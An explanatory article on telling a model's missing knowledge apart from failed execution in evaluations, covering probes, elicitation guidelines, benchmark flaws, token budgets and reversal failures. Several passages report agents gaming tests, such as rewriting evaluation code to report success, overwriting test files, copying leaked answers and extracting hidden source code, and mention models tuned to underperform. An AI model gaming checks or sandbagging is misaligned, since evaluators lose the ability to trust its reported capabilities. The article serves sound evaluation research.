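# Separating knowledge failures from execution failures in model evaluations

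## What a wrong answer can show about a model

Evaluators measure what a language model can do by giving it questions and counting the correct answers. This count does not show why the other answers were wrong. The model may lack the fact or skill that a question requires, or it may have what it needs and still produce the wrong output. Methods for telling these cases apart range from rereading the question to altering the model's internal computation while it runs. New training data can supply a missing fact, while a model that already has the fact may need only a better prompt or more time. The distinction also matters when assessing whether a model is dangerous, because a failed test does not always mean that the model lacks the skill.

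A wrong output is a *knowledge failure* if the tests applied did not find the needed information or skill in the model, and an *execution failure* if they did. A better test can therefore turn a knowledge failure into an execution failure.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight Google model, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but the model's most likely answer, with a probability of 76%, was BMW, which makes an engine also called B58.

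That answer could have several causes. Gemma's training text may not have mentioned the bus, so the model never learned who made it. The model may have learned the fact in a form that this question doesn't retrieve, because "B58" leads to the engine. The right answer may have been available when the model chose, but another answer was more likely. If a model writes out its reasoning first, the right answer can also appear partway through and be missing from the final answer. The test may also be at fault, if the question is ambiguous or the answer key rejects a fair reply such as plain "Volvo".

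### How a transformer reaches an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens (so the list for "B58" can reflect the "Volvo" before it), and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's list separately. Each part adds its result to the token's list. A token's *hidden state* at a given layer is its list after that layer.

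After the last layer, an output step converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is a *logit*. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which the evaluator sets. The difference in logits between two competing answers is the *logit margin*. At temperature 1, a token with a margin of 2 over another is about 7.4 times as likely. A sampler then draws a token according to the probabilities or, at temperature 0, takes the most likely one. The program appends that token to the text and runs the model again to get the next token. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of their probabilities, and an unlucky first token can lead the model to a wrong answer that was not its most likely answer overall.

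A transformer uses the same number of layers for an easy question as for a hard one, which limits how many steps it can do before the first token of a direct answer. Written reasoning loosens that limit because each token the model writes becomes input for its next pass through the layers. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites theoretical work in which each added token widens the range of problems a transformer can solve. Written reasoning also adds places where a solution can go wrong.

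### Scoring a ranking with AUC

Much of the evidence about what information a model holds comes from ranking candidate answers. A method scores each candidate, and the evaluator checks whether the correct ones score higher. The result is usually summarized as *AUC*, the probability that a random correct candidate scores higher than a random incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

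Gekhman and colleagues compared six candidate answers to the Volvo question, two of them correct. Their scores included the probability that Gemma generates the answer, the probability that it outputs "True" when prompted to judge whether the answer is correct, and the output of a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict correctness from Gemma's hidden states.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe score |
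|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Generation probabilities order three of these pairs correctly, because "Volvo" scores higher than every incorrect answer except "BMW" and "Volvo Buses" scores lower than all four. This gives an AUC of 3/8, or 0.375, which is worse than chance. Asking for a verdict of "True" orders five pairs correctly and ties on one. AUC conventionally counts a tie as half, so the result is 0.69. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly.

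A perfect AUC on one question is weak evidence, because a random ordering of six answers would put the two correct ones on top one time in fifteen. The case for such hidden knowledge has to rest on many questions (Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700). AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. The probe scored even "Volvo Buses" below 0.5, so anyone who read its scores as the chance of being correct would have rejected all six candidates.

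### Competence and performance

The idea that a system can have knowledge that its behaviour doesn't show is older than language models. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in concrete situations. His theory describes an ideal speaker with no lapses of memory or attention. Recorded speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so linguists have to infer the underlying rules from imperfect performance.

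Chomsky added that speakers can be wrong about the rules they follow. Language models can do the reverse, stating a rule correctly but failing to follow it. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 could correctly explain how to compare decimals and still answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. (Zhang uses "competence" to mean reliable execution, which is close to what Chomsky calls performance.) Zhang attributes the failure to fixed limits of the transformer design, a 2025 judgement about models working without tools or written reasoning. Whatever the cause, explaining a skill is also performance, so an evaluator cannot treat a good explanation as a direct measure of the skill.

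Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction between competence and performance to machines. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas someone who speaks only English and cannot follow Mandarin lacks the knowledge. To tell the two kinds of failure apart, a researcher removes the suspected obstacle and tests again. Infants drop their toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, and this failure does seem to reflect a lack of competence.

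Firestone finds both outcomes among image classifiers. Some label a pattern of visual noise "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list, and people who had to choose from such labels agreed with them more often than chance would predict. But when other researchers trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, all nine stayed at or near chance, and Firestone could find no obstacle that would explain the failure. Anyone who attributes a failure to performance therefore has to name an obstacle whose removal would help, because otherwise any failure could be excused the same way.

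Millière and Rathkopf restate the distinction without the word "knowledge", which some readers would reserve for people. Competence becomes a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They then name three kinds of obstacle for language models:

- **Task demands.** Models often look worse at grammar when a prompt asks which of two sentences is better than when researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied".
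- **Too little computation.** An experimental model that can repeat its internal steps filled a blank with "jars" after a few repetitions and with the correct "glow sticks" after more.
- **Interference.** Small transformers that had already formed a general method for modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) still made errors while memorised answers competed with it.

The Volvo answer has the look of interference, with the engine crowding out the bus, though the scores in the table cannot establish that.

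Evaluators have applied the phrase "ideal conditions" unevenly to people and models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks why researchers should discount human slips as mere performance while demanding near-perfect accuracy from models. It allows that researchers may need to excuse some model errors or start counting human errors under matched conditions. Unmatched conditions can skew results, as in a comparison Millière and Rathkopf describe, where people beat models on nested sentences after receiving instructions and training that the models did not get. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that a single success or failure does not settle whether a model has a capacity.

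### What it means for a model to "try"

A correct answer can also mislead. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that picks every token at random. It will produce any given correct answer on some run, even though it can do almost nothing. They also imagine telling a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asking it for 23 + 34. The model gives the right sum without doing any addition.

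Their definition is meant to exclude such cases. A model has a capability if there are background conditions (a prompt template, a sampling method and so on) under which, across many queries, the outputs best explained as directed at the task reliably succeed. They call being directed at the task "trying" and make no claim about intentions.

One proposed behavioural test checks whether a model is trying to do the task. The output should change when the evaluator makes a relevant change to the prompt, such as replacing "23 + 34" with "24 + 34", but not when the change is irrelevant, such as rewording it as "the sum of 23 and 34". The evaluator discards outputs that fail this test and measures success on the rest, which separates refusal from inability. On this account, training a model to decline harmful requests mostly lowers how often it tries, and doesn't change how well it would do if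 it tried.

Harding and Sharadin admit that the test cannot separate two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour. They also say that for some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input may be relevant. Behaviour alone, they add, is never enough to decide which explanation is best, so an evaluator may have to look inside the model.

A harder problem arises if safety training works so well that no prompt ever gets the model to attempt hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it has lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin's possible fix is to require that some suitable action be practically available to the model. They would measure availability by the probability of the outputs that count as performing the action, but someone would still have to decide below what probability an action counts as unavailable.

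In the Volvo question, an evaluator could keep "B58" and replace "Volvo" with another maker. If the answer stayed "BMW", the output would be better explained as a correct reply about the engine. It would then fail the test for trying, and it would not be evidence against Gemma's ability to name the maker of a bus.

### Three standards for having a capability

The *output standard* is the rule that a model has a capability only if its ordinary outputs show it. The best argument for this standard is that people receive the model's outputs, so a fact missing from them is no use to the person who asked. Evaluators can also apply it without access to the model's internals, and it leaves no room for excusing wrong answers. Its weakness is that very different problems can produce the same pass rate. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a made-up model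 that attempts ten tasks four times each. A pass rate of 60% could mean that the model has lost four tasks and solves the other six every time, or that it has lost reliability and solves nine tasks on some attempts but none of them on all four.

Under the *decodability standard*, a model knows something if that information can be read from its internal states. The probe's column in the table favours this standard, because the hidden states carry enough information to rank both correct answers first, even though "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples and the researchers had to add it to the list by hand. Gekhman and colleagues also raise a safety concern, that knowledge a model does not normally express could surface unexpectedly. However, a probe learns from labelled examples, and its success shows only that the information can be read, not that the model's own computation uses it.

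Under the *recoverability standard*, a model has a capability if a stated amount of prompting, sampling, tooling or training brings it out. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) gives a clear example. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" incorrectly in all 1,000 runs with a question-and-answer layout, and correctly in all 1,000 with a plainer one. The parameters were identical, so the error cannot come from an inability to make the comparison. The evidence is weaker than the counts suggest, because runs at temperature 0 largely repeat one another and only this pair, of the five Sandoval tried, showed the full reversal. However, the model also answered correctly in the plain layout for three other pairs, including one with the larger number second, so a habit of picking the first number would not explain its successes.

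The phrase "a stated amount" matters in this rule because the chance of seeing an answer rises with the number of samples. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) gives the formula. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. "Volvo" had a probability of 0.012, so ten samples would include it about 11% of the time, a hundred about 70%, and a thousand almost certainly.

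Repeated failure also doesn't prove that a model can't succeed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) notes that 128 samples without a success show only that the true success rate is below roughly 2.3%, with 95% confidence. An evaluator who drew 128 answers from Gemma would miss "Volvo" entirely about one time in five.

Evaluators should also state any other help the model received. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, measures success on a task when the model works unaided, when it is given correct earlier steps, and when it is given incorrect ones. A model that fails unaided but succeeds with the correct steps can do the last step, so the problem is in an earlier one. When the help is training, Harding and Sharadin suggest that the computing power needed could measure how hard a capability is to elicit.

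Gemma does not know who makes the Volvo B58 bus by the output standard, because it says BMW, but it does know by the decodability standard. By the recoverability standard, the verdict depends on the sampling budget. One sample will probably be wrong, while a hundred will probably include "Volvo", although someone would still have to pick it out from many answers of "BMW". Even then, Gekhman and colleagues suspect that "Volvo" may have come up only because the word is in the question, the sort of coincidence that Harding and Sharadin want to exclude. An evaluator therefore has to name a standard, and a budget if the standard is recoverability, before classifying the wrong answer as a capability gap or a slip.

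The result also depends on how answers are scored. Gekhman and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and it accepted "Volvo" as correct. A grader requiring an exact match with "Volvo Buses" would have rejected that answer and found no correct ones even in a thousand samples.

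## Ruling out faults in the test, the tools and the scoring

A wrong answer is evidence about a model only if the test worked. A bug can cut the question out of the prompt, and a tool can crash and return nothing even though the model took the right step. A wrong answer key marks correct answers as errors, a refusal means the model never attempted the question, and a small token budget can stop a model that would have finished. An evaluator who overlooks one of these faults will record a knowledge failure even though the test didn't measure what the model knows.

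This check comes first because it is easy to do and later tests depend on it. It requires only the transcript of a run, the answer key and the scoring code, whereas reading hidden states requires access to the model. A probe is trained on answers labelled correct or incorrect, so a faulty answer key would also make the probe unreliable.

More can go wrong when a model works as an *agent*, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. The model's own errors can accumulate over a long task, and the *scaffold*, the code and tools around the model, can also fail at any step.

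### METR's three kinds of failure

In March 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published guidelines for *elicitation*, the effort evaluators make to get a model to show its full capability. METR wanted to measure what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work on it, which is a version of the recoverability standard. Its reasons were that someone might steal or retrain the model, that users of a popular model will try many prompts, and that a developer might have adjusted the model to fail these particular tests.

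The evaluator starts with basic elicitation, which means training the model to follow instructions and use tools, giving it the best available scaffold, and keeping whichever version performs best. The evaluator then sorts the remaining failures into three categories.

| Category | Definition | METR's examples | Treatment on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Easy to fix, and the fix works on nearly all tasks | Truncated instructions; an ethical refusal; an unchecked answer submitted with plenty of budget left | Fix and rerun, patch and continue, or count as a success |
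| Real | No obvious fix | Wrong reasoning about a tricky technical concept; trouble using information from earlier in the context | Leave as a failure |
| Tradeoff | Easy to fix on one task, but the fix may do harm on others | Checking each step so carefully that the budget runs out; a browsing tool that misreads some websites | Treat as spurious, or leave as a failure after trying to fix it on practice tasks |

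The evaluator does most of the repair work on a separate set of practice tasks, the development set. The evaluator fixes or patches every spurious failure and tries to reduce the others with training or a better scaffold, until all the major types of failure have been dealt with, or the five biggest causes if new ones keep appearing. The model attempts the test tasks only after this work is done. Without this separation, an evaluator could keep adjusting the scaffold until it fitted the test. METR therefore treats a development score well above the test score as a warning sign.

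Counting a spurious failure as a success is the riskiest of the permitted corrections, because nobody has seen the model finish the task. A model that refused at the first step was not trying, in Harding and Sharadin's sense, so its refusal doesn't show whether it would have succeeded. Removing the refusal and running the task again produces evidence of that, so it is safer than changing the score based on a guess.

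METR's categories also mix knowledge failures with execution failures, because METR sorts failures by how easy they are to repair. A model that doesn't know today's date lacks a fact, but METR calls the resulting failure spurious because one line in every prompt would supply the date. A model that cannot use something it read earlier has the information, yet METR lists this as a real failure. An evaluator who removes the spurious failures will therefore remove some true gaps in knowledge along with the faults in the test, and the remaining failures will include some execution failures.

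When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way. It also had not confirmed by experiment that the types of failure form natural clusters or behave as expected, and it described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

Later experience partly supported the categories. A METR staff member, discussing tests of OpenAI's o1 model, estimated informally that in experiments with earlier models, about 50% of the issues METR classed as spurious could be fixed with a little effort. The same person said that METR's working criteria were broad and included many problems that staff did not expect to fix quickly. The other half may have needed more work rather than a more capable model. Even so, an evaluator who counted every "spurious" failure as a success would have credited those models with a good deal that nobody had got them to do. However,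 METR also saw o1-preview, an early version of o1, improve substantially at agent tasks after a few days of human effort.

### What transcripts show about scores

Pass rates hide all of this, so someone has to read what the agent did. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, make the case for systematic study of an agent's inputs, its actions and its outputs. They collected examples of faults that had lowered scores:

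- A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of agent tasks, led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%.
- CORE-Bench accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.
- Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit lab, raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) underestimated models' hacking skills because some models refused outright and others stopped engaging without explanation.

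For AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, researchers analysed 6,390 transcripts and found faults in tool use as well as refusals.

Other faults raised scores. Web-browsing agents found the test's dataset online and copied the answers. Coding agents looked up a later version of the software they were supposed to repair, and some agents rewrote the evaluation code so it reported success.

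Kirgis and colleagues then examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent acts as an airline's customer-service representative and must follow a written policy. They judged 25 of its 50 tasks to be flawed: nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The benchmark is usually scored by the share of tasks an agent passes on all of several attempts, in this case five. After the researchers dropped the flawed tasks, the average score across 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

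Those percentages come to about 10.4 tasks out of 50 and 10 out of 25. The agents reliably passed about ten tasks in both cases, so nearly all of the rise comes from removing tasks that they hardly ever passed five times in a row. Because those tasks were flawed, failing them was poor evidence of inability. But removing them doesn't show that the agents could do corrected versions.

Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that agents almost never passed and tasks where more capable agents failed more often, and their instructions to automated reviewers excluded successful runs. This is a sensible way to find unfair failures, but it will miss unearned passes. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found many unearned passes in the same test. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change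 to a non-refundable ticket, and the scoring code checks only that the database stays unchanged. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38%, ahead of the 35% for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Zhu and colleagues drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the skill being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the scoring code reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. They applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks and found that seven failed on task validity and seven on outcome validity. The errors in measured performance reached 100% in relative terms.

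In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any of the work. KernelBench, a test of code for graphics chips, ran the code on inputs of only one shape and memory layout, which overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, later changes to websites broke 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, so the leading open-source agent scored 28 points too low on that section.

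The checklist includes steps that developers can take before any model takes the test. They can write a program that solves each task automatically, which shows that the task is possible, and look for odd patterns in trial runs. When Zhu and colleagues revised CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, they noticed that agents always succeeded at one type of attack. The agents were reaching the target server by a shortcut, and success rates fell by 10% once the researchers closed it. CVE-Bench had also passed any agent that got the word "SLEEP" into a database log, whether or not the command ran, which inflated performance by 32.5%.

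### How the token budget changes scores

An agent can also fail on a sound test because it runs out of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026), a study led from AISI, measured how much this matters. The study gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far larger token budgets than usual. When a transcript grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers, and half the runs included feedback on whether each answer was right.

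| Benchmark | Subject | Largest typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
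| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains also combine the effects of longer work and extra guesses, because a run counted as solved if any of its submissions was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 8.3 points without it.

The measured gain also depends on the starting token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a mid-2026 summary of this research, reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The much smaller gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points are measured from the largest budgets already in use. An evaluator who stopped at 1 million tokens would have missed the 25% improvement.

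To judge whether a budget was large enough, McFadyen and colleagues looked at how fast the score was still rising at the limit. If $y(t)$ is the score after $t$ tokens, and $c$ is the limit, the rate is

$$g = \frac{y(c) - y(c/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treated a rate below 1 as levelling off, which means a gain of less than about 0.3 points over the last doubling. By this measure, all six models on TerminalBench and all ten tested on AISI's short hacking tasks were still improving when they ran out of tokens. Some of their failures may therefore have been failures of the budget.

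A flat curve is better evidence of a limit in the model, but the limit could also lie in the scaffold or in how the evaluator divides up the tokens. On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget, so a lack of tokens probably does not explain the remaining errors.

Small token budgets hurt most on long tasks, because the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a computer network, and no model it tested finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. The best models succeeded 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks that take about 14 hours when given 50 million.

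This problem is fairly new in hacking tests. AISI and the company Irregular found that models since November 2025 could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger. Many earlier models levelled off quickly because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. AISI now looks for a "minimum informative budget", beyond which a model stops reaching harder tasks.

### Limits on the evaluator's judgement

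A central weakness of METR's method is that someone has to judge whether a failure looks fixable. A developer who wants a model to appear safe has a reason to call failures real, and a rival's evaluator might call the same failures spurious. METR acknowledged in its guide to these resources that misclassified failures could make an estimate too high or too low.

Careful reviewers disagree even without such motives. Kirgis and colleagues compared their list of flawed tasks in τ-Bench Airline with one from Amazon researchers, and the lists agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks. That is well above the 25 or so expected if two reviewers each flagged about half the tasks at random, but the nine disputed tasks could still move a score by many points. Given the same job, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, compared with 25 for the human reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues recommend written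 criteria, checked against human labels on transcripts that weren't used to draft them.

METR's guidelines limit when a failure of disposition, such as laziness or a bad habit, can count as spurious. An attentive person without expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct it, and it should recur in the same direction. For example, a model that always assumes a task must be easier than it looks has a habit that training could correct. But if a model's estimates of token use are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, METR counts the failure as real.

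METR's rules for rerunning tasks deliberately make it harder to discount a success than a failure. Reruns and exclusions for spurious failures must not lower the total score, and METR regards a significant drop as evidence of gaming. Evaluators may discount a suspicious success and rerun the task only if they find a clear bug or if a new human attempt shows that the task has become significantly easier. These rules protect against hiding a capability but sometimes overstate one, which makes more sense when the evaluation is meant to determine whether a model is dangerous.

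A third party can then review the transcripts. Every failed run needs a written explanation. The reviewer checks that the failure was real or a tradeoff, and that the evaluators either tried to fix it on the development set or had a permitted reason not to. METR also suggests having a second team try to improve the score substantially.

The most direct check uses a *password-locked* model, which is trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. The evaluators run their whole procedure without the password and see whether they recover the full score. They already know what the model can do, so they can check their judgement against a right answer. However, METR did not require this check. A failure trained into a model on purpose may also be easier to undo than one that arose by accident.

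None of these rules settles what to do when a model cheats. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden methods more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds half the time. Under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. When cheating counted as success, it was more than 270 hours. Excluding the cheating runs was a third option, but Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that this would have discarded data from some of the most informative tasks.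 Like a refusal, a run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly.

Outside review continued through late 2026, with limits on access and publication. In its 2024 guide, METR had hoped that a small, experienced team could do adequate elicitation within a month. In September 2026, METR had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5, used five tasks, and called the result preliminary (METR, 2026). Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. OpenAI had also required approval of what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol, but it gave METR the model's raw written reasoning, which helps a reviewer see why a run failed.

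By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities METR tracks had become harder to measure. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, but readers cannot retrace its judgement on that evidence. Kirgis and colleagues propose anonymising transcripts and giving independent evaluators controlled access to them. In autumn 2026, AISI introduced Transect, an open-source program that helps evaluators check their interpretation of a run against the transcript.

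## Asking again in other words, with more attempts and with time to think

After ruling out faults in the test, the evaluator asks the model again under different conditions. The evaluator can reword the question, reverse it, offer answer choices, restore the text in which the model probably learned the fact, sample more answers, or let the model reason first. These retests need only the model's outputs, so they also work on commercial models whose internals outsiders can't inspect. A correct answer on a retest suggests that the first error was an execution failure, unless the new conditions gave away part of the answer.

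Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) combined most of these tests in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* One of their examples is the question "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" A model that cannot answer "Oasis" may never have learned the fact (an "empty shelf"). Or it may have learned the fact from a sentence about Oasis, so it can name the club when asked about the band but not the band when asked about the club (a "lost key").

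### WikiProfile and its five profiles

Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. Every fact links something named earlier in the source text to something named later, for example Oasis to the Boardwalk.

- Two tasks test *encoding*. The model sees the source text up to the point where the club's name should appear. It either continues the text or answers a question about the missing name.
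- Four questions test *knowledge* and leave out the source text. Two direct questions ask for the club in different words, and two reverse questions ask for the band.
- Four more are multiple-choice versions of the knowledge questions.

Thirteen models answered each question eight times without thinking and eight times with it. "Thinking" covers any reasoning that a model writes before its answer, whether through training or because the prompt asks for it. If $c_q$ answers to question $q$ are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the grade for that question is

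$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

A model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5. It *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks without thinking, and it *knows* the fact if it passes all four knowledge questions. These definitions give five profiles, shown here with the percentage of facts in each for three models.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
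|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them without thinking. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but did not know directly. Increasing model size mainly improved encoding. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

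Rare facts showed a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models store most rare facts but have trouble recalling them, whereas earlier researchers had usually blamed errors about rare facts on limited storage.

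### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

Knowing is defined more strictly than encoding, since it takes four successes in four tries rather than one in two. If a model passed every question independently 90% of the time, it would count as encoding $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of facts but knowing only $0.9^4 = 66\%$. A third of the facts would look like lost keys, meaning encoded but not known, even though no question was harder than any other.

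The same arithmetic applies to the real results. If GPT-5 passed each question independently 78% of the time, it would count as encoding 95% of facts, which matches the real result, but as knowing only 37%, compared with the real 62%. The definitions alone could therefore produce a larger gap than the one observed. Their actual effect is smaller because questions about the same fact are not independent, since a model that has learned a fact well tends to pass all of them.

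They could also produce the result for rare facts. Pass rates of 93% for popular facts and 77% for rare ones would reproduce Gemini 3 Pro's encoding rates. If the questions were independent, these pass rates would also put the two groups 40 points apart on knowledge, about twice the observed difference. A wider gap in recall than in encoding is therefore weak evidence that rarity has a special effect on recall.

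Calderon and colleagues ran several checks that bear on this problem:

- **Stricter thresholds.** Even when a model needed a grade above 0.99 to pass, the strongest models still encoded nearly all facts. Their successes on the encoding tasks were therefore not narrow majorities. But the rule of one in two against four in four stayed the same at every threshold.
- **Wording.** In 104 comparisons of questions close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural ones, no difference was significant after correction for multiple testing. Neither wording was harder on average, but a model could still miss different facts under each, and the definition of knowing would penalise it for both.
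- **Direction.** In the larger models, 40–50% of the facts that counted as unknown failed only on the reverse questions.

GPT-5's failure rate depends heavily on whether reverse questions count. Of the facts it encoded, it passed both direct questions on 82.9%, both reverse questions on 74%, and all four on about 65%. So it failed to "know" about 35% of encoded facts, but it reliably gave roughly half of those in the original direction. For an evaluator who only wants to know whether GPT-5 can say where Oasis first played, the failure rate is nearer 17%. Even that figure uses a stricter standard for knowing a fact, which requires passing both of two questions, than for encoding it, which requires passing either of two. A fairer test would compare the contextual question with the same question without its context.

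The results for thinking give the encoding label more support. With thinking, models recalled 40–65% of the unknown facts they encoded but at most 20% of those they did not, so the label does predict which errors a model can correct. It is reasonable to conclude that strong models often encode facts they fail to recall. The 25–33% figure is specific to this definition of knowing, so it does not measure how often such models get ordinary questions wrong despite having the answer.

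Under this definition of knowing, one faulty question in four is also enough to make a fact count as unknown. The researchers reviewed 237 facts for which four leading models all failed at least one question, and removed 43. They then checked 50 facts that three of the four models had got wrong, and found three more errors.

### Reversed questions

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) first described how models can fail to recall a fact when asked for it in the opposite direction. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, for example that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When given the parents it had named and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time. This gap could partly reflect that text about Tom Cruise is much more common than text about his mother, so the researchers also trained GPT-3 on invented facts in a fixed order. After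 training on sentences such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", it could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time, but could give the description from the name only 0.1% of the time.

GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so the model's problem was not with the logic. But when GPT-3 had seen facts only in sentences that put the name first and then had to find the name from the description, it gave the right name no more probability than a random one. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a controlled study, also traces the problem to the order of the training text and finds that training on both orders largely removes it.

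Calderon and colleagues regard reversal errors as failures of recall, because the models had no such trouble with multiple-choice questions. In that format, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. However, a list of options can turn a reverse question back into a direct one. If "Oasis" is on the list, the model can check where Oasis first played, which is the direction it learned. A correct answer then shows that the model stored the fact, but not that it stored a link from the club to the band.

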